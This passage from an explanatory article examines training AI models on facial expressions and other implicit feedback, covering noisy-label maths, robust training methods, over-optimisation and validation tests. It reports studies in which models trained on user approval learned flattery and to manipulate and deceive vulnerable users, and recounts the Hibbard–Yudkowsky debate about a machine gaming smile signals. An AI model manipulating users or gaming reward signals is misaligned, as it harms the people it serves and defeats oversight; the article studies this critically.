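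Another of their tests is more relevant to faces. They introduced errors into good answers and gave the models three kinds of simulated feedback. Explaining how to fix the error raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 81%, while saying only that something was wrong raised it to 60%. The large model's rate rose from 86% to 96% with the explanation and to 90% with the less specific feedback. A frown at best conveys that something is wrong. It is also less reliable than the simulated feedback, which was always correct, because people also frown when they are concentrating.

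### Brain signals

Some researchers measure brain activity instead of facial expressions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people each judged 130 generated images while wearing a 64-electrode cap. Software using the EEG correctly identified whether they were satisfied with an image 80.7% of the time. The researchers asked for each judgement twice in a row and dropped the images on which a person's answers differed, which removed many of the hardest cases.

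They also built a system that rewrote the prompt and generated a new image whenever the EEG suggested dissatisfaction. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%. But they compared the final images only with the first attempts, so a system that always rewrote the prompt several times might have done as well without EEG.

Other studies use brain signals to judge what a machine does, with less impressive results. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) measured blood flow in the brains of 25 people who watched or controlled simulated robots and game characters. The software distinguished good from poor performance with an F1 score of 67%, and it worked badly on new people unless the researchers first calibrated it to them. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned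 Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) trained a simulated robot arm with EEG responses to errors. The arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% when it was rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions, and 54% with a detailed hand-written reward. The EEG came from existing recordings of people who had not watched this robot.

Collecting brain signals may be worth the trouble for people who can't speak or move easily, the group Zhang and colleagues have in mind. For most users, wearing an electrode cap is far more of a burden than pressing a rating button.

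### The signals side by side

The accuracy figures below come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the signals directly. The EEG study removed images that people judged inconsistently, while FERGI included pairs that people ranked next to each other. The figures for written reactions measure how well software finds feedback, not whether the feedback is right.

A fairer comparison is how much each signal improves the predictions software makes from the outputs alone. Faces raised the accuracy of the three image models in FERGI by 2.8 percentage points, while mouse movements and gaze raised accuracy on text by roughly 5 to 9 points. However, the image models were already right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for text, so faces had less room to help. To rank the signals properly, researchers would have to record the same people's faces, gaze and mouse movements while they judged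 the same outputs.

| Signal | What was compared | Sample | Accuracy | Cost to the user | Main systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | The same person's choices three days apart | 10 people, 75 pairs | 68% repeated | Time and attention | Favours what pleases immediately, such as flattery |
| Face (FERGI) | Two images from one prompt | 33 people, 3,734 pairs | 59% | Being filmed | Smiles at funny failures, frowns of concentration |
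| Mouse and gaze (Chang and colleagues) | Two chatbot answers | 59 people, 695 pairs | 61–64% | Being tracked, and filmed for gaze | Lingering on confusing answers, scrolling through long ones |
| Written reactions (Liu and colleagues) | Messages with and without feedback | 108 labelled conversations | 61% of detections correct, 36% of feedback found | Typing a message | Praise for harmful answers |
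| EEG (Zhang and colleagues) | Satisfactory and unsatisfactory images | 10 people, 130 images each before exclusions | 81% | Wearing an electrode cap | Possibly responds to noticing a mistake, not to dislike |

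## What the errors do to a model trained on them

If a developer trains a model on facial reactions, many of the preference labels will be wrong. If the errors are random, we can calculate how much extra data would make up for them.

### If the mistakes were random

In the most favourable case, every label has the same probability e of naming the wrong item, whatever the item and whoever the viewer. If people prefer A to B, a share 1 − e of the labels will favour A and a share e will favour B, so A leads by 1 − 2e instead of by 1. A smaller lead takes more data to detect. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the lead quadruples the number needed:

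labels needed to match one clean label ≈ 1 / (1 − 2e)²

Facial reactions in FERGI had a pair accuracy of 59.35%, so the error rate e is .4065 and the lead shrinks to .187 of the size it would have with clean labels. It would take about 29 facial labels to match one clean label.

| Pair accuracy | Error rate e | Remaining lead (1 − 2e) | Labels needed to match one clean label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | .10 | .80 | 1.6 |
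| 80% | .20 | .60 | 2.8 |
| 70% | .30 | .40 | 6.3 |
| 59.35% | .4065 | .187 | 29 |
| 55% | .45 | .10 | 100 |

By this formula, FERGI's 3,734 pairs contain about as much information as 130 pairs labeled without errors. But people's deliberate choices contain errors too. If choices match stable preferences 80% of the time and faces match them 66% of the time, as the earlier estimates suggest, one choice contains only as much information as three or four facial labels.

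Collecting many facial comparisons could also make up for their poor quality. Users of Google's coding assistant rated about 6 turns in 1,000. If a camera could supply 1,000 usable facial comparisons instead, they would be worth about as much as 35 clean labels.

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that Chang and colleagues used with mouse movements. The proof assumes that the error rate is below one half, the same for every pair, and known to the developer. It also assumes a simplified language model that already produces a wide enough range of answers before training.

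### Correcting for a known error rate

Random mistakes make preferences look weaker without reversing them. If 90% of people prefer A and 40% of the labels are flipped at random, 58% of the labels will still favour A. A model trained on those labels would learn the right order but underestimate how strongly people prefer A.

Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by changing the loss, the number that training tries to make small. Let L be the ordinary loss for the label as recorded, and L′ the loss if the label were the other way round. The corrected loss is

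[(1 − e) L − e L′] / (1 − 2e)

Suppose A is better, and the model currently has a loss of 0.50 for "A is better" and 0.93 for "B is better". With e = .4, a correct label gives a corrected loss of −0.36 and a wrong one gives 1.79. Since 60% of the labels are correct, the average is 0.50, the same as with clean labels. But the individual losses vary widely, so the method still needs more data.

The researchers tested robust DPO on a small language model learning to write positive film reviews. They used 10,000 training pairs, reversed 40% of the labels at random, and scored the reviews with a sentiment classifier. They also tried conservative DPO, an earlier method that blends the two losses without removing the bias, and applied all three kinds of loss to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward model.

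| Training method | Clean labels | 40% wrong, no correction | 40% wrong, conservative loss | 40% wrong, robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | .99 | .88 | .83 | .99 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | .99 | .78 | .87 | .94 |

The result is encouraging because this error rate is almost the same as FERGI's. By the formula, the 10,000 labels were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which was evidently enough for this simple task. But the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment and added the errors themselves. With real preference data from conversations, where they didn't know the error rate, the gain was smaller. Robust DPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO.

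Other methods try to reduce the influence of suspicious pairs. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) adds a parameter that controls how much each pair counts, though developers may have to tune it for each application.

### Slower learning or learning the wrong thing

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied when noise merely delays learning and when it reverses it. They analysed group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Their rewards are either 1 or 0. The outcome depends on

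J = share of good answers rewarded − share of bad answers rewarded

If p is the proportion of bad answers, it changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so bad answers die out when J is above zero and take over when it is below. To test this, the researchers trained a small model to write Python code and corrupted its rewards by different amounts. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

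The viewer in the earlier example smiled at 70% of the pictures they liked and 40% of the rest, so J is .30. Training on those smiles would improve the model, but slowly. If users instead smiled at 30% of good answers and 40% of infuriating ones, J would be −.10, and training would push the model toward infuriating answers.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that noise also makes training settle at a worse point. This may differ from Rad and colleagues' result because their main derivation leaves out a penalty that developers usually add to stop a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength β, training multiplies the odds of a good answer by e^(gap/β), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and the gap is the difference in average reward between good and bad answers. Suppose a model starts with equal numbers of both and β is 0.5. With clean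 rewards, the gap is 1 and the model ends up with 88% good answers. With smiles that have a J of .30, the gap is .30 and the model ends up with 65%, however long it trains. A developer who knew J could fix this by weakening the penalty.

### When mistakes depend on the content

Training on smiles can eventually make a generator worse, even with a positive J, if some bad outputs get more smiles than good ones. Suppose half of a generator's pictures are good, 45% are dull failures and 5% are funny failures. Viewers smile at 50% of the good pictures, 10% of the dull failures and 70% of the funny ones. They smile at 16% of the failures overall, so J is .34. Good pictures and funny failures both get more smiles than average, so both become more common at first, and the developer sees the generator improve. But once the dull failures are rare, good pictures get fewer smiles than average, and funny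 failures start to replace the good pictures.

Adding more viewers doesn't help. Suppose 90% of pairs contain ordinary pictures, and a viewer's expression matches their preference in 65% of those pairs. In the other 10%, one picture is funny because it failed, and the viewer's expression matches their preference only 30% of the time. The table shows the result when the developer goes by the majority of viewers' expressions.

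| Viewers per pair | Correct on ordinary pairs | Correct on pairs with a funny failure | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 30% | 62% |
| 11 | 85% | 8% | 77% |
| 101 | 99.9% | under 0.1% | 90% |

Overall accuracy improves from 62% to 90%, but the system becomes almost certain of the wrong answer about funny failures. Similarly, a reward model trained on 100 comparisons would score a funny failure 0.85 points above the better picture, give or take 0.43. With 10,000, the margin would shrink to 0.04, but the estimate would still be 0.85 points in the wrong direction.

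Robust DPO would make this worse. If a developer measured an average error rate of 38.5% and corrected for it, the correction would multiply every observed lead by more than four, including the lead of the funny failures.

In FERGI, participants ticked "amused" for 368 of 2,217 images, about one in six, which is often enough to matter. Feng and colleagues' network raises an image's score for smiles, raised cheeks and stretched lips, all of which increased when people were amused. But it lowers the score for wrinkled noses and parted lips, which also increased with amusement, so it is hard to tell whether amusing failures score too high overall.

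Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that a fixed error rate is unrealistic for ordinary annotators too. They cite earlier work in which 10% more reversed labels could lower a model's win rate by 30%. Their method estimates a separate error rate for each pair of answers from their length, how predictable the text is, and how far apart the model scores them. It ignores a pair with an estimated error rate of 50%, and above 50% it can treat the label as evidence for the opposite preference.

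That would be the right treatment for funny failures, but the developer first has to identify them. Suppose that viewers' faces favour picture B over A 60% of the time. This could mean that 70% of people prefer B and the error rate is 25%, or that 30% prefer B and the error rate is 75%. Both cases give the same facial data, so the developer would need some explicit ratings to tell which is true.

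Xu and colleagues prove that their method works if its estimates of the error rates are accurate. They estimate those rates by relying on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before memorising individual mistakes, which helps when the mistakes are scattered. But people's tendency to smile at funny pictures is itself a general pattern, so a network would probably learn it early and treat it as a preference.

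The error rate also varies between people, because classifiers read some faces better than others, and it changes over time, because expressions drift during a session. If more than half of a person's labels are wrong, training on them would push the model away from that person's preferences.

### A blank face is not dislike

Often there is no reaction to interpret. In the large advertising study, software found no expression in 45% of the videos. A system that gives one point for a smile and nothing for a blank face treats those viewers as if they disliked what they saw.

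Developers face the same problem with clicks and copied text. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, the example is a user who copies a useful factual answer but rarely copies anything from a casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. The researchers separate having a preference from acting on it:

observed reaction = preference × action

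Each term is 0 or 1, so a reaction appears only when the person both likes the answer and is inclined to show it. Applied to smiles, this gives four groups:

| | Inclined to show liking | Not inclined to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the picture | Smile | Blank face |
| Doesn't like it | Blank face | Blank face |

Suppose 100 people look at a cartoon and 100 look at a landscape.

| | Cartoon | Landscape |
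|---|---|---|
| Viewers who like it | 60 | 80 |
| Chance that a viewer who likes it will smile | 50% | 10% |
| Viewers who smile | 30 | 8 |
| Share of blank-faced viewers who like it | 43% | 78% |

Counting smiles makes the cartoon look almost four times as popular as the landscape, although more people like the landscape. Dividing each count by the chance that someone who likes that picture smiles at it recovers the true number of people who like each one, 60 and 80. A blank face lowers the chance that the viewer likes the cartoon from 60% to 43%, which is moderate evidence against it. For the landscape, a blank face lowers the chance only from 80% to 78%.

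In practice, nobody knows the chance of a smile in advance, so Wang and colleagues train one network to predict preference and another to predict whether people will act on it. For each answer without a reaction, they use both predictions to estimate how likely it is to belong to each of the three silent groups. They then update the networks with those estimates and repeat.

They tested the method on three collections of rated chatbot answers and measured how much of the variation in people's real preferences it predicted. Treating silence as dislike predicted 12%, 15% and 55%. Their method predicted 31%, 52% and 79%, while the best existing alternative predicted 28%, 48% and 75%. Their method's advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when few of the people who liked an answer reacted to it, as is usual with facial expressions.

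However, the researchers simulated these reactions, starting with explicit ratings and generating the missing feedback. Whether an answer got a reaction depended on whether people liked it, and the researchers hid or revealed reactions to liked answers at random to reach a chosen rate. The simulation therefore doesn't seem to include the difference between factual answers and casual conversation that motivated the method, or the one between cartoons and landscapes.

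The method's two networks are also hard to tell apart. If 30% of viewers smile at a picture, it may be that 60% like it and half of those viewers smile, or that 30% like it and all of them smile. The equations treat preference and action the same way, so swapping the two networks would fit the reactions equally well. Wang and colleagues prove that their estimates are unbiased only if the networks already assign the right probabilities to the groups. For faces, a developer could separate the two by asking some viewers whether they liked the picture.

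Two further assumptions fit faces badly:

- **Preference and action are unrelated once the content is known.** This may be reasonable for copying, where people mostly copy what they need. But someone who loves a picture is more likely to smile at it than someone who mildly likes it, so the people who smile are not typical of everyone who likes it.
- **A reaction always means liking.** The paper acknowledges that people sometimes click by mistake. Misleading smiles are much more common than misclicks, because people also smile out of frustration, out of politeness and at funny failures.

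Faces have one advantage over copying, which is that people can frown. A better model for faces would have three outcomes (smile, frown and blank), each with one probability for viewers who like the content and another for viewers who don't. Estimating these probabilities would require a larger number of explicit ratings.

### Searching too hard for a good score

Even a weak score can be useful for choosing between outputs. Suppose a developer generates 100 pictures and keeps the one with the best facial score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If the score correlates with true value at .18, about as strongly as frowning did in FERGI (in the opposite direction), the chosen picture's true value is on average

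.18 × 2.51 ≈ .45

standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by true value would gain the full 2.51, but .45 is still a worthwhile improvement. Under these assumptions, searching through more pictures always helps, although the gains become smaller.

Training goes wrong when rare outputs get very high scores for the wrong reason. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is a hilarious failure. Suppose also that these failures score 4 standard deviations above the mean on average, with the same spread as other pictures, but their true value is 2 standard deviations below the mean.

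| Pictures to choose from | Average true value, bell curve only | Average true value, with rare funny failures | Chance of choosing a funny failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | .28 | .25 | 1% |
| 100 | .45 | .24 | 9% |
| 1,000 | .58 | −.79 | 53% |
| 10,000 | .69 | −2.0 | 99% |

With 100 pictures, the developer still does better than choosing at random, but with 1,000 the choice is worse than random, even though its facial score is higher. This over-optimisation would probably not show up in a test on a random sample, because the failures lower the overall correlation only from .18 to .17.

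A reward model can automatically score 10,000 versions of every picture, far more than anyone would film viewers looking at. Reinforcement learning goes further than choosing the best of a batch, because it changes the generator so that rare high-scoring outputs become common. Penalizing the generator for moving far from the original model slows this change, but also limits real improvements.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's objection

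People were arguing about machines that over-optimise smiles well before anyone had trained a machine on smiles. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed that machines far more intelligent than people should have values based on human happiness. He thought fixed laws would be too ambiguous to control such machines. Under his proposal, simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build this ability permanently into more complex machines, which would learn to do whatever made people happy.

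Hibbard suggested that the machines also learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, rather than follow smiles blindly. He warned against reducing values to one number, such as average happiness, because a machine could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, objected that the machine could satisfy this goal without making anyone's life better. In a 2003 message quoted in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he suggested that it could drug people into euphoria or manufacture vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. The design would appear to work until the machine had the power to do this.

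Part of the objection in Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* concerns the examples that teach a machine what a smile is. A classifier might be trained on photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats, none of which shows a microscopic smiley face. A rule that counts the smiley face as a smile fits all the photographs as well as a rule that doesn't. People know which rule they want because they know what the machine is for, but that knowledge isn't in the photographs.

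The other part assumes the classifier recognises human smiles perfectly. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could force people's faces into permanent smiles.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the first part contradictory because the machine would be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. In *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that any society able to build such a machine could also build a classifier better than human observers. By then he had also changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning to recognise happiness, and people would confirm or reject what it had learned.

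Hibbard was right that classifiers would improve, and they could learn to exclude a drawing of a smiley face. But a machine that can tell a drawing from a real smile may still have a goal that either would satisfy, so intelligence alone doesn't answer the first part of the objection. If people kept checking, that would help with unfamiliar cases, but Yudkowsky replies that the machine could then produce the signs of agreement instead, just as it could produce the smiles.

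The second part is more relevant to current systems because it doesn't depend on a classification error. A viewer who laughs at a badly drawn hand is really smiling, so even a perfect classifier would count the smile. A generator needs no special intelligence to exploit this, since ordinary training will favour whatever raises the score. Yudkowsky's prediction about a superintelligent machine remains conjecture, but the table above shows the same pattern on a small scale, where the score helps until the search is powerful enough to find the exceptions.

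### Models trained on user approval

The best evidence of what might happen comes from chatbots trained on deliberate signs of approval. The GPT‑4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

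An earlier experiment isolated the effect of feedback by using simulated users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained language models to get good ratings in conversations such as therapy and travel booking. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. These were small models by today's standards, and real users may not react as simulated ones do.

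In live tests, Han and colleagues' training increased Love reactions by as much as 28%, but the model trained hardest also learned the sentimental goodbyes described earlier. *RLHS* found that delaying the feedback can help. Models trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome helped people achieve their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings.

Some of this should carry over to faces, because it follows from how reinforcement learning works. If flattery, jokes or warm goodbyes make people smile, training a model on smiles will produce more of that behavior, whether or not users are better off. People also react with their faces sooner than they give ratings, so they have less time to notice that a flattering answer was wrong.

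It is harder to predict whether faces would be worse than thumbs-up ratings. Users can withhold a thumbs-up from a chatbot that is obviously flattering them, but they may smile before they have thought about it. But flattery might make some people wince, which a thumbs-up button can't record. A system that films users could also learn which of them smile most easily at flattery, as the models in the 2024 experiment learned which users they could manipulate.

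Experiments with systems trained on faces have not so far tested these possibilities. The taxi only had to choose between passengers and obstacles, and the drawing program's larger, smiling cats may show over-optimisation or just a style that people like. To find out, researchers would have to train a chatbot or image generator more and more strongly on facial reactions, and ask people at each stage whether they still preferred the results.

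## How to validate facial feedback before training on it

Training a model more and more strongly on facial reactions is expensive, but cheaper tests can show beforehand whether the signal is good enough to try. Social scientists have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to computer systems. A measurement is reliable if similar inputs give similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Random errors make a measurement less reliable, while systematic errors make it less valid (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

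Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that US health programmes used to pick the patients who most needed extra care. The software estimated need from the cost of treatment. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less than white patients with similar needs, and in one such model only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this. Similarly, software that predicts smiles perfectly can still be wrong about preferences.

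A facial score has convergent validity if it agrees with other sound measures of the same preference. It has discriminant validity if it doesn't also vary with things that have little to do with preference, such as mental effort. It has predictive validity if it predicts related behaviour that wasn't used to build it, such as whether people keep a picture.

Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, but developers still have to decide whether to go ahead. The stopping points below are judgement calls, so developers should set the exact numbers before seeing any results.

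| Test | Question | Data needed | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the preference | Do people have a stable preference to predict? | Choices or considered ratings, repeated after a delay | People's repeated choices agree little more often than chance |
| 2. Predict within each person | Do facial reactions show which of two items a new person prefers? | People and settings left out of the fitting | Accuracy could plausibly be 50% |
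| 3. Compare with the content | Do facial reactions add to what the item itself reveals? | Predictions for the same pairs from a model that sees only the content | The gain could plausibly be zero, or is too small to justify a camera |
| 4. Run controls | Does the score follow liking or something else? | Shuffled faces, blank items, varied order and light | Shuffled faces still predict preference, or blank items get reactions as large as real ones |
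| 5. Compare groups | Whose preferences does the system misread or miss? | Enough people in each group | Accuracy for a group is no better than guessing, or most of its members give no usable signal |
| 6. Train a small model | Do people prefer the result? | Blind choices against models trained on shuffled reactions and on ratings | The model doesn't beat the shuffled control, or ratings do better for the same cost |
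| 7. Keep asking | Does the signal still work after training has changed the outputs? | Explicit ratings after release | Facial scores rise while ratings stall or fall |

### A stable preference to predict

Comparing facial expressions with ratings is useful only if the ratings are sound. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the ratings used to train chatbots are not, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or form one on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. When the researchers removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer are probably stable.

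According to Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, and to predict what people choose. The developer of an image generator could check this by filming people as they look at pairs of pictures, then asking them the next day, with the camera off, which picture in each pair they would keep. A week later, the developer could ask which one they would delete. The delay also keeps a passing mood from affecting both the facial reaction and the choice. If a product gives advice, its developer should wait to ask the later question until people know how the advice worked.

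People should be able to say that they have no preference, because survey answers change a lot when "don't know" is an option. The developer also needs to decide in advance whether to measure preference by choices or ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher, so a developer who collected both could report whichever better matched the facial expressions.

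If people's two choices agree only 55% of the time, the earlier formula gives each choice a 66% chance of matching a stable preference. Even a perfect signal would then seem right only 66% of the time, so there would be little point in filming people.

Even consistent answers can mislead, because one person may always use "helpful" to mean informative while another always uses it to mean emotionally supportive. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, but asking people to explain a few of their answers might. Cui and colleagues avoided the problem by paying viewers according to a known reward, but this works only when success can be defined in terms of money.

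### New people and new settings

For each pair, the software uses one person's reactions to predict which item that person preferred. The developer has to choose the facial movements, the time lag and any cut-offs without using data from the people in the test. Feng and colleagues did this for FERGI, but all their participants used the same website and looked at pictures from the same generator, so the 59% accuracy may not hold for other material. A developer who plans to film people using a chatbot on their phones needs test recordings of people doing that, including some with other people in the room.

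Suppose the developer expects 59% accuracy and wants an 80% chance of telling it apart from guessing at the usual 5% significance level. If every pair is independent, the number of pairs needed is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.59 × 0.41)) / (0.59 − 0.50)]² ≈ 240

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Each is multiplied by a measure of how much a single right-or-wrong result varies, under guessing for the 1.96 and at 59% accuracy for the 0.84.

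FERGI's 33 participants supplied about 113 pairs each. Assuming that results for two pairs from the same person correlate at .05, the earlier adjustment for repeated judgements multiplies the required 240 pairs by 1 + (113 − 1) × .05, or 6.6. The test then needs about 1,600 pairs.

| Pairs from each person | Pairs needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 20 | about 470 | about 23 |
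| 113 | about 1,600 | about 14 |
| 500 | about 6,200 | about 12 |

Filming more people is therefore more useful than filming the same people for longer. If the correlation were .10 instead of .05, the test would need about 2,900 pairs from 26 people, so it's worth estimating the correlation in a pilot. Fourteen people may be enough to show that predictions are better than chance, but far too few to represent a product's users.

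Pairs from the same ranking overlap, which complicates calculating the margin of error. A developer can allow for this by resampling whole people. With 33 participants, the computer draws 33 names at random, allowing repeats, recalculates the accuracy for that group, and repeats the process thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the margin of error.

### The gain over the content alone

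Jacobs and Wallach quote earlier researchers as saying that people distrust a new measure if it disagrees with an established one, but don't need it if the two agree exactly. For facial feedback, the established measure is a model that predicts preferences from the content, and a facial score is useful only if it corrects some of that model's mistakes.

In FERGI, facial reactions raised the accuracy of the combined image models by 2.84 points. Detecting a gain this small takes far more data than showing that the facial score beats guessing, because only pairs where the score changes the model's choice provide evidence. If it changes one choice in six, a 2.84-point gain means it corrects about 9.8% of all choices and makes about 6.9% wrong. Detecting that difference would take about 1,620 independent pairs, or 10,700 pairs from 95 people under the same assumptions as before. A study the size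 of FERGI would detect the gain less than half the time.

Developers should also compare facial feedback with a model that uses the user's earlier ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward models fitted to individual people. Facial feedback is attractive mainly because it shows personal taste, so if a few past ratings from each user give the same improvement, the camera is unnecessary.

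### Control conditions

A developer can test the analysis by shuffling each person's recordings among the items that person saw, then repeating every step, including the choice of facial features. Accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it stays higher, the analysis is finding patterns that aren't there. This check could have shown how much the mouse-movement study by Chang and colleagues raised its accuracy by including the test pairs when choosing features.

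Swapping recordings between people who saw the same items tests whether the recordings capture individual preference. Mauss and colleagues recommend random pairings of this kind to separate a person's own response from the response the material produces in everybody. If another viewer's face predicts a person's choices as well as their own face does, the recordings reveal only general taste, which a content model could learn from other people's ratings. This test isn't possible with FERGI because each participant saw different pictures.

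Blank items, such as a grey rectangle, show how much reaction the software reports when there is nothing to react to. FERGI's baseline clips could serve the same purpose. Software given only those clips should predict preferences no better than chance. If it did better, the likely explanations would be the order of the pictures or the participant's mood.

Order, light and the webcam feed need their own checks:

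- The developer shows items in random order and measures how well an item's position alone predicts its facial score.
- The developer plays the same recording of a face to the camera under different lighting. Any change in the score comes from the equipment or the software.
- The developer hides the webcam feed from half the viewers, chosen at random. If their results differ from those of the other half, the final system should hide it from everyone.

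Viewers really do smile at funny failures, so none of these controls would detect a system that rewards them. A test of discriminant validity would detect it. The developer takes pairs of items that a viewer liked equally and checks which item gets the higher facial score. If the funnier item scores higher in 70% of these pairs, the score reflects amusement as well as liking. The same method can test for the effects of answer length, text difficulty and smiling people in pictures. If the score fails the test, it may still be usable, provided the developer can recognise the affected content and leave it out of training.

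### Differences between groups

Researchers found the fault in the health software by comparing Black and white patients with the same predicted costs and finding that the two groups differed in health. Similarly, a developer can compare people from different groups who have the same facial score and check whether one group liked the item more.

Comparing accuracy between groups takes many more people than the other tests with recordings. To have an 80% chance of telling 59% accuracy in one group from 54% in another, a developer would need about 1,540 independent pairs from each group. With 113 pairs per person and the same correlation of .05, that means about 90 people per group. A study with ten people per group could easily miss the difference, so failing to find one would not show that the system treats both groups equally.

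The developer should count everyone recruited. In FERGI, three people's videos showed only the logo of the recording software, and another person had only a tablet, which didn't work with parts of the study. Real users will have similar problems, which may be more common among people with older devices. The results should include how many people had no usable video and how many hardly moved their faces.

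It is harder to identify people whose reactions are uninformative. If someone's facial reactions are unrelated to their preferences, the accuracy of predictions based on those reactions will still usually fall between about 41% and 59% over 113 pairs by chance. The developer would need several hundred pairs per person to identify such people with any confidence. Explicit ratings can replace facial reactions for these people, as long as training gives the ratings enough weight.

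### A small training trial

If the signal passes these tests, the developer can train one copy of a small model on facial reactions, a second on the same reactions shuffled among the items, and a third on explicit ratings. People who took no part in the recordings then choose between the models' outputs without knowing which model made them. Comparing the first copy with the second, a control the sketch study lacked, shows how much of any improvement comes from the facial reactions.

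A fair comparison with ratings has to use the same budget. Suppose the developer pays people to look at pairs of pictures. Viewing a pair takes 20 seconds, and choosing between the two pictures takes another five. An hour then produces either 180 facial comparisons or 144 choices. By the earlier estimate, one choice contains as much information as three or four facial comparisons, so ratings would be a better use of the money.

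Facial feedback can compete with ratings only when people are already looking at the outputs and recording their faces costs almost nothing. In that case, the developer should compare the few ratings that real users would volunteer with all the facial data they would supply. The developer should also weigh the users' loss of privacy.

If people choose the face-trained model's output 55% of the time, a test needs about 780 independent choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. With 20 choices per judge and the same correlation as before, that requires about 76 judges. The developer should repeat the comparison at several training strengths.

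### Ratings after release

A trained model may produce outputs unlike any in its reward model's training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends collecting new data repeatedly to deal with this. For facial feedback, the new data should include explicit ratings, because new recordings would contain the same kinds of misleading smiles as the old ones.

The developer should ask a random sample of users instead of relying on the few who volunteer. With 400 independent comparisons a month, the margin of error on pair accuracy is about five percentage points, so one month of data is enough to detect a fall from 59% to 50%, but not a fall to 56%.

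Random samples can miss rare failures, so the developer should also ask people to judge the outputs with the highest facial scores, where over-optimisation is likely to appear first. If facial scores keep rising while people's ratings don't, the developer should stop training on faces and return to the last version that people rated well.

### Safer uses for a weak signal

A system can also use facial reactions to decide when to ask for feedback, and train only on the person's answers. Suppose 10 of every 100 pictures are failures, and people frown at 40% of the failures and 10% of the rest. They will frown at 13 pictures, four of which are failures. Asking after a frown is therefore about three times as likely to find a failure as asking after a random picture. If someone frowns for another reason, the system asks an unnecessary question instead of training on a wrong label.

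*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers active learning, which means choosing which examples to ask about so that each answer is more useful. A system that asks only after frowns would learn too little from people who rarely frown. To correct this, it can also ask about a random one in ten of the other pictures and count each of those answers ten times. In the example, asking after frowns finds four failures, and the random questions find an average of 0.6, which counts as six. This gives the correct total of ten, provided people answer when asked.

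Another option is to train only on strong reactions. FERGI's results suggest this would reduce random error, but it wouldn't reduce systematic error, since people may laugh hardest at funny failures. It is safer to use reactions to decide when to ask people for their opinion, because they can then explain that they laughed at a picture they didn't like.

### Consent changes the signal

Asking for consent affects both who appears in the recordings and how they react. Feng and colleagues note that people may not want to turn on their cameras outside a study. Those who refuse may have different tastes from those who agree, and better software wouldn't correct for that.

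Cui and colleagues explained the purpose of their recordings to participants only afterwards, so their results may not hold for a company whose users know that their faces train the product. The company could test this by giving half its test participants a general notice about the camera and the other half the full explanation, then comparing accuracy. If the signal works only with the general notice, the company can't use it openly.

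### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, *Prohibited practices*). The reasons given on the European Commission's *Recital 44* page include the power that employers and schools have over people, and "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition. The recital names limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and colleagues use to judge facial expressions.

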